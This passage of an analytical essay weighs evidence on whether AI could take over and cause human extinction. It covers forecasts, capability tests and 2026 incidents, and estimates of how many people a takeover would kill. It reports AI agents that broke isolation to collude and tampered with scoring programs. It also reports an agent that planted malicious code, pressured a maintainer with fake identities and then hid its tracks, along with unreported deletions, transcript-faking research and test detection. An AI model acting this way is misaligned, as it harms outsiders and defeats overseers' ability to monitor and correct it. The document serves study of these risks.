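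The speed of the robot build-up is much more doubtful. Starting from 50,000 humanoid robots a year, output would have to double about every ten weeks to reach a total of 100 million in two and a half years. This isn't impossible, since a superintelligent AI with a government's support might convert car factories or need fewer robots. But factories have never increased production of anything so complicated that quickly, and the scenario shows only that the events could happen in this order.

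The team behind *AI 2027* has changed its dates several times. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. By January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

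The dates then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project put real progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. They now think an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

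All these revisions concern work an AI can do on a computer, so they move the expected start of the robot build-up earlier but don't show that it would take less time. AgiBot and Unitree, which make about three-quarters of the world's humanoid robots, had together produced about 38,000 by September 2026. That suggests a world total of around 50,000, or one humanoid robot for every 160,000 people.

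## What tests and incidents show about current systems

No AI system of late 2026 could keep itself running without people. Tests and incidents can still show how close these systems are to the other abilities they would need to cause human extinction, such as doing research, breaking into computers, persuading people and working together. The same tests and incidents also give some evidence of what AI systems do when breaking the rules would help them finish a task.

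The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence up to the start of 2026. More than 100 AI experts contributed and had full control of the content, while 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to a summary by AI Governance Tracker, the experts judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. ASIS, an association of security professionals, noted that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and that some call it implausible.

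People could lose control of AI without anyone dying, so systems that can't cause a loss of control are presumably far from being able to cause extinction. But Bengio and colleagues published in February, before several of the most informative tests and incidents.

### The speed of AI research

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

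Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement behind this, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

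Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what is holding research back. METR's conclusion is more credible than the company's own word because METR took no payment and was free to disclose that the redactions had happened, but it is still one team's judgement about evidence that almost nobody else has seen.

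Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on both the quality of its algorithms and the computing used to train it. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and computing for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, they count equally:

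speed of discovery = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the speed of discovery with the same computing would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because later discoveries take more work. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour had a weight of three-quarters and computing one-quarter, tripling the speed of discovery would take only 4.3 times the labour. Staff estimates of their own productivity are also weak evidence, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

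AI could speed up research tenfold and still be unable to do it alone. METR reported that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

For the extinction claim, this is the best evidence so far that AI can do much of the work of developing a new technology, at least when that technology is AI. It is much weaker evidence about research that depends on physical experiments. METR was uncertain how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability, and the scores are becoming less useful as models approach full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026)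 that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

### Biology

Researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon usually measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task. Written tests measure uplift poorly, because being able to answer questions about laboratory work doesn't mean being able to do it.

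*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. About 5.2% of the participants with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

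Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, since even twice as many people finishing with AI as without it could reasonably have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical individual task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but those models are now well over a year old.

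In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that usually takes specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

Even an 11% success rate is useful, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance, 20 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But binding to a target is only an early step towards making a protein that has an effect in a living body. People also chose the targets and did the laboratory work.

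Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

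Neither the thresholds nor the trial measures the ability to cause extinction. A weapon could kill thousands or even millions of people, and so justify strict safeguards, without coming close to killing everyone. No uplift trial examines how a disease would reach isolated islands or what the attacker would do about people who anticipated the attack.

Uplift trials are also a poor test of extinction risk because they measure how much an AI helps a beginner, whereas an AI that wanted to cause extinction could hire experts or use automated laboratories. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore only mildly reassuring about such an AI. A large effect on beginners would likewise have been alarming evidence about terrorism but weak evidence about extinction.

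### Breaking into computers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The review found it unclear how much Mythos helped to discover flaws in practice, because the organisations with access had reported many more flaws than usual but had also spent much more on looking for them.

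The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) that early users still had to direct such models and check their findings.

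An incident in July gave people less reason to think that AI needs a human to direct an attack. OpenAI was running agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by themselves in many steps. While they were supposed to be taking a test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to.

Breaking into one technology company is very different from controlling the physical systems that RAND thought extinction would require. Operators at a chemical plant, for example, can close valves by hand. The incident mainly shows that a system can carry out a serious attack on a real organisation without a human choosing the target.

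### Working together

The Hugging Face incident also bears on whether large numbers of AIs would cooperate, a weak point in the takeover argument. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

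Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it or tamper with it.

Karnofsky's original argument left open how AIs would form an alliance. These agents formed something like an alliance without anyone arranging it, and some took risks for the group. This makes cooperation among AIs more plausible than when he wrote.

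However, all the agents belonged to one company, worked on the same benchmark, and would benefit from the same trick. The incident did not test whether AIs from rival companies would trust each other. It also lasted only days, whereas people would have months or years to notice and break up a conspiracy that had to build an industry.

### Persuading people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments that tested how well 19 AI models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to each person, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

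The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gave opinions after a conversation. They did not have to do anything difficult or keep a secret, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. An AI that needed human help to take over would have to get people to act, perhaps for months and at some risk to themselves. Persuading someone to help a stranger break the law is much harder than making them slightly more favourable to a tax.

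One real attempt at the harder kind of persuasion failed. In July 2026, during an AISI test, an AI agent invented several people and used them to pressure a programmer, who refused to comply. The attempt is more useful as evidence of the agent's conduct than of its skill.

### An attack nobody asked for

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the test and affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed.

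In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

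The agent's reasoning described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. If it had good grounds for this, the attack would look like an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with no connection to the real internet. They started just before the agent submitted the code, using the summary of earlier work that it relied on. They added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the agent continue. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer directly.

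After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the rules. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also counted Mythos 5's bad arguments. For example, it might infer that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use these assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, a conclusion that let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motivation was to complete the task.

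To find out whether other models would do the same, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main kind of reason it gave in runs where it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
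| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 attacked often in the replay, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation, but never in these challenges, where GPT-5.5 would have had to do it itself. Its failure to attack here seems to reflect a lack of skill at least as much as a lack of willingness, so a model like this could become more dangerous just by becoming more capable.

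### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Hacking challenges reward devious thinking, so behaviour in them may not carry over to other work. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case where an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

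OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The differences between companies suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. Still, at a rate of 0.8%, a million similar runs would include about 8,000 with cheating. Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios with opportunities to cheat, so the rate in everyday use may be much lower.

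Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than killing someone, but cheating in training may lead to worse behavior. InternetUA also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

### What the incidents suggest about motive

None of these systems seems to have wanted power, and none showed any wish to hurt people. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to beat a scoring program. This behavior fits the theoretical worry that an AI might harm people who are in the way of its goal, and it gives no support to stories in which AI hates humanity.

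It is hard to say how far this behavior would extend. An agent that will deceive a stranger to finish a test might still refuse to do anything that could kill someone. No published test has given a system the real ability to kill large numbers of people. The agents' tasks were also short and narrow, and wanting to finish a test gives an AI no reason to control the world afterwards.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did seems most relevant to extinction. When asked, it usually recognised that the attack would harm a real person, so we can't assume that an AI will behave well just because it can tell right from wrong in conversation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

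Serious incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring only if Claude can recognise misconduct in the transcripts it reviews. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar attack, because the agent's reasoning made it look acceptable.

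### Models that recognise a test

Later Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 challenges. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models had better aims or were better at recognising a test.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and an attack on a target that doesn't exist harms nobody. But in July, Mythos 5 had described its target as simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

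This problem will probably get worse as models improve. A model that usually detects when people are testing it has one of the abilities it would need to bide its time in the way Karnofsky described, and good test results become less informative about it. There is no evidence that any current model is biding its time in this way, and the agents in the July incidents did not.

### Whether the February judgement still holds

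The February judgement rested on the systems' shortcomings in planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and on their limited access to the real world. Later findings weaken it most on hiding and oversight. In the AISI incident, an agent covered its tracks when someone became suspicious. The agents at OpenAI researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, which investigators rely on to find out what happened, and built prototypes of techniques for faking parts of them. The evidence on planning has changed less. Agents kept up an attack for several days, but a takeover would need plans that survived for months or years while people tried to interfere.

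The agents had internet access mostly because AISI had allowed it, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It has since begun tightening its controls. The February judgement looks strongest on resistance to shutdown. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, and no agent had tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems.

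These findings weaken, but do not overturn, the judgement that current systems are unable to cause a full loss of control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not acknowledged at the time. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current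 ones. If models are improving twice as fast as before, any such assessment will go out of date in about half the time.

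## Whether an AI in control would let people live

No current AI system could take over the world, but if a later one did, whether people lived would depend on what it wanted. An AI that did not care about people either way might kill them while pursuing some other goal, and much of the argument is about how likely that is.

### Why an AI might seek control

Control over the world would help an AI achieve most goals, even though very few goals are about ruling it. An AI can do more of whatever it is trying to do if it has more computers and energy, and it can't do anything if people switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, repeats an old example credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem, might take over Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job.

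Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a more recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Developers train AI on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The AI might learn to seek power in general, and then do so in the real world. Amodei thinks a large population of very capable AIs would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over if it chose to. But he says people who treat that choice as inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong.

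Amodei's main objection is that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that the AI has a single narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the human writing they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, rather than leaving it to work out a method and conclude that seizing power would help.

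Amodei still considers the danger real. He suggests that an AI might absorb the plots of stories about robot rebellions, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. He thinks there is reason to worry about a system that is intelligent, persistent and hard to control, even without knowing which of these will happen.

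Amodei's alternative is in some ways more worrying with regard to extinction than the theory he criticises. An AI that wanted power only as a means to something else would have no particular reason to kill people who were no longer in its way, whereas an AI that thought humanity deserved to die would. But an AI that had picked up human motives might also have picked up some kindness.

### What an indifferent AI would do

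Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them all because it could use the things they need to live, including the energy in living things. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would release about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. If that is right, this energy is a weak motive for an AI that could collect sunlight for years.

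The Sun matters more. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and Earth would then freeze. Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI alignment, thought people were more likely to die from the side effects of fast industrial growth on Earth itself. Waste heat shows how this could happen, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Leaving out effects such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse,

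new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added heat ÷ heat from the Sun)^(1/4)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. Suppose machines got their energy from nuclear fusion, or from sunlight collected in space and beamed down:

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings needed | Heat added, as a share of heat from the Sun | Warming |
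|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | About 6 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 1,200 times | About 10 | 20% | 13°C |
| 6,000 times | About 12.5 | 100% | 54°C |

An industry that doubled every year would become dangerous in this way after about a decade and make the whole planet unlivable a couple of years later. But heat also impairs machines, so an AI would have its own reasons to move most of its industry into space before then.

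Soares also pointed out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. Killing them would prevent that, but so would watching them. An AI with robots everywhere could easily assign several guards to every person.

Soares answered the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars. Many of the remaining horses are alive because someone likes having them around. He concluded that people would be safe only with an AI that liked having them around, and he doesn't expect developers to know how to build one. He has said that his argument about resources applies only to a truly indifferent AI, and whether real AIs would be indifferent is a separate dispute.

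### The price of sparing people

Christiano replied that Soares should have talked about amounts. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. The AI's main loss from sparing people would be delay, since keeping Earth livable would force it to expand more slowly at first. Christiano thought the delay would be something like a month, which is one part in 12 billion for an AI that planned to use the resources of other stars for a billion years.

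People spend larger shares than that on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that each year to protect wild places that most of the people paying will never visit. So a faint preference for keeping people alive would be enough for an AI to let them live, if nothing else got in the way. Christiano expects AI preferences to be messy enough that some faint preference about people is quite likely. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, mostly because AIs might be fighting each other or might be too weak to take over without killing.

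Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* answers a cruder version of the argument, that AI will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. He could easily afford to spend that much, so whether he does depends on whether he wants to.

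Yudkowsky is clearly right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so would take few resources. He also showed that the size of the solar system hardly matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1 part in 150,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so without leaving the planet. But this doesn't refute Christiano, because his argument is about an AI that already has a very slight desire for people to live. They disagree about whether an AI that had taken over would have even that slight desire.

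People probably couldn't secure their survival by working for an AI. Under the economic rule of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries that trade hot dogs for buns save one hour and five hours of work, respectively. But the rule assumes that both countries continue to exist. A person's work could still be worth less to an AI than whatever else it could do with the land and sunlight that keep that person alive.

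### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it would help if an AI cared slightly about humans. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, argues that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, which would be hard to achieve. Its other preferences would affect how it acted on that concern. People who love nature might still get rid of parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them first.

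Yudkowsky and Soares give many examples of how an AI's concern for people could go wrong. An AI might grant any wish, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might keep humans in a small habitat and hold them forever to the moral views of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

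Most of the examples are about whether people would have a good future, which is much harder to achieve than survival. People stuck forever with the morals of the 2020s, for example, would still be alive. To avoid extinction, an AI only has to care about something that requires living humans, and that seems much easier to achieve than getting it to care about everything that makes human life worthwhile. Survival still isn't guaranteed, because a copy of someone's mind in a computer, or a creature the AI had designed to be a more pleasing kind of human, might satisfy the AI just as well.

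### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate how many people would die if AIs took over. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they are useful because he gives a number for nearly every step of the argument.

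He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive. Like Christiano, he thinks keeping people alive would require very little sacrifice. It would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and deprive them of well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. They could give up even less by letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in a shelter.

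Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people. They might care a little about humans. Other beings, such as aliens they meet later, might offer them something in return for sparing people. He also includes deals between parties who never communicate, where each acts on a guess about what the other would do. An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation somebody set up to see how it treats humans.

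Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. One reason is that the AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would lose it about 1 part in 1,200, which is almost a million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

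Competition could also keep an AI from protecting people. If several AIs are racing and their industries double every month, one that stops for a month to protect people ends up half the size of its rivals. Each AI could therefore lose a great deal by waiting alone, even though the group would lose almost nothing if they all waited. Finally, an AI might never get around to saving people, much as large organisations often neglect tasks that need few resources when nobody there considers them important.

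Greenblatt lowers the 20% to about 15% because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than slightly. The chance that they have a motive and that it is sufficient is then

85% × 85% = about 72%

That leaves 28%. He reduces it to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and adds his estimates for the other two causes:

| Cause of death | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
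|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Treating the causes as independent would give about 22%. He thinks that in the other 75% of cases about 35% of people would die on average, so the expected share of humanity killed is

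25% + 75% × 35% = about 51%

He doesn't show how he reached the 35%, but his other figures give nearly the same result. By his numbers, if someone survives, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%, together about a third.

In estimating the chance of extinction, Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone completely different, but not if they agree to live on as minds in a computer, even if no human bodies are left. He also looks only at the first 300 years after the takeover. His 25% could therefore be higher or lower if extinction meant strictly the death of every human being.

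The 85% figure matters most. One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, reasoning that developers who could make an AI care about people in a lasting way would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good objection, because a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong. But training can go badly wrong without removing all concern for people, just as an employee who embezzles from a company may still not want anyone there to die.

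In Greenblatt's model, industrial expansion kills everyone if the AIs don't care about people at all. He puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15%, which happens to match his 15% chance that the AIs have no such concern. With the reader's figure for no concern, the same reasoning gives an 85–90% chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone, or a little less if some AIs don't want to expand.

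### Nearly everyone or nearly no one

John Clark Levin, who has also written about the risk of extinction, praised Greenblatt's work but expects a much sharper split, with a superintelligent AI killing either very few people or practically everyone. He gives a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

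These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's. Levin says they imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That works if the 63% are the futures without a takeover, which leaves a 37% chance of one:

29% ÷ 37% = about 78% chance of extinction given takeover

If partial killings left half of humanity dead on average, the expected share killed would be 78% + 22% × 50% = 89%, the figure he reports.

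| Given a takeover | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | About 25% | About 78%, including cases with a tiny remnant |
| Average share of humanity killed | About 50% | About 89% |

Levin thinks people would fight back if an AI let its factories ruin the climate. Those who saw the oceans heating up would resist desperately, and the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. It would need an odd mixture of motives to disarm everyone gently and then let billions die as a side effect.

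This is a good argument if people can still fight at that point. Greenblatt starts from AIs that already hold effectively all power, so resistance might be no more than a nuisance. This difference in assumptions may explain much of the gap between the two. An AI that is still taking over has reasons to kill people that it would lose once it had won. A very capable AI might win before its factories had done serious damage, while a weaker one might have to fight through the whole period.

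Levin also argues that societies hold together under attack until their defences fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Unlike the passengers on an airliner, though, people are spread around the world. Past mass killings have often left many of the targeted people alive. Most Jews in France and Belgium survived the German occupation, for example, but outside armies ended that occupation, and none could end a worldwide takeover. Industrial heating fits Levin's view better. In the calculation above, only a few doublings separate a planet that is getting uncomfortable from one where nobody can live, so if industry kept growing, the planet would soon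 pass from the first state to the second.

The split matters less than it seems to. Greenblatt's 35% is an average, which could combine futures in which nearly everyone dies with futures in which hardly anyone does. Levin's estimate is higher because he assigns no probability to a takeover that kills few people. If 10 of his 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the chance of extinction given takeover would fall from 78% to about 62%, and the average share killed from 89% to about 70%.

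Levin's 29% covers both extinction and futures in which a few people survive in captivity. If those futures made up half of it, the chance of extinction given takeover would be about 39%, much closer to Greenblatt's figure. Levin doesn't separate the two outcomes, presumably because they would be almost equally terrible.

Levin's last reason is that AI may not be rational enough to act on a faint preference. He says that current systems usually defy people because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious character, and he expects the same of more capable systems. The agents in the July 2026 incidents fit this only partly, since they reasoned badly but mostly to finish their tasks. If Levin is right about more capable systems, people are much less protected by the fact that an AI would lose little by sparing them, because an AI in that state might kill them even if it lost a lot by doing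 so. Amodei's list of strange motives supports this concern and suggests that Greenblatt's 4% for an active wish to kill may be too low.

### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control, and eventually their lives, without any AI trying to take either. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the *Gradual Disempowerment* argument, describes two ways people influence institutions. They do so deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and it would lose that reason if machines did the work and the fighting.

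The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence governments, and AI-generated culture could make people more willing to accept the result. Nobody would have to plan this, since each company or ministry would just be choosing the cheaper or better way to do something.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence falls, though they may still be better off than before. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of income fell to 1%, they would have ten times today's income. Absolute disempowerment means that people become less able to get what they need.

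Having a small share of all income could leave people without enough food, because some things, such as land, don't grow with the economy. Farms cover more than a third of the world's land. If AI-run businesses also wanted this land and it went to the highest bidder, people with 1% of all income might be able to afford only about 1% of it. They could have ten times as many machine-made goods and still go hungry, unless machines could also make cheap food on very little land.

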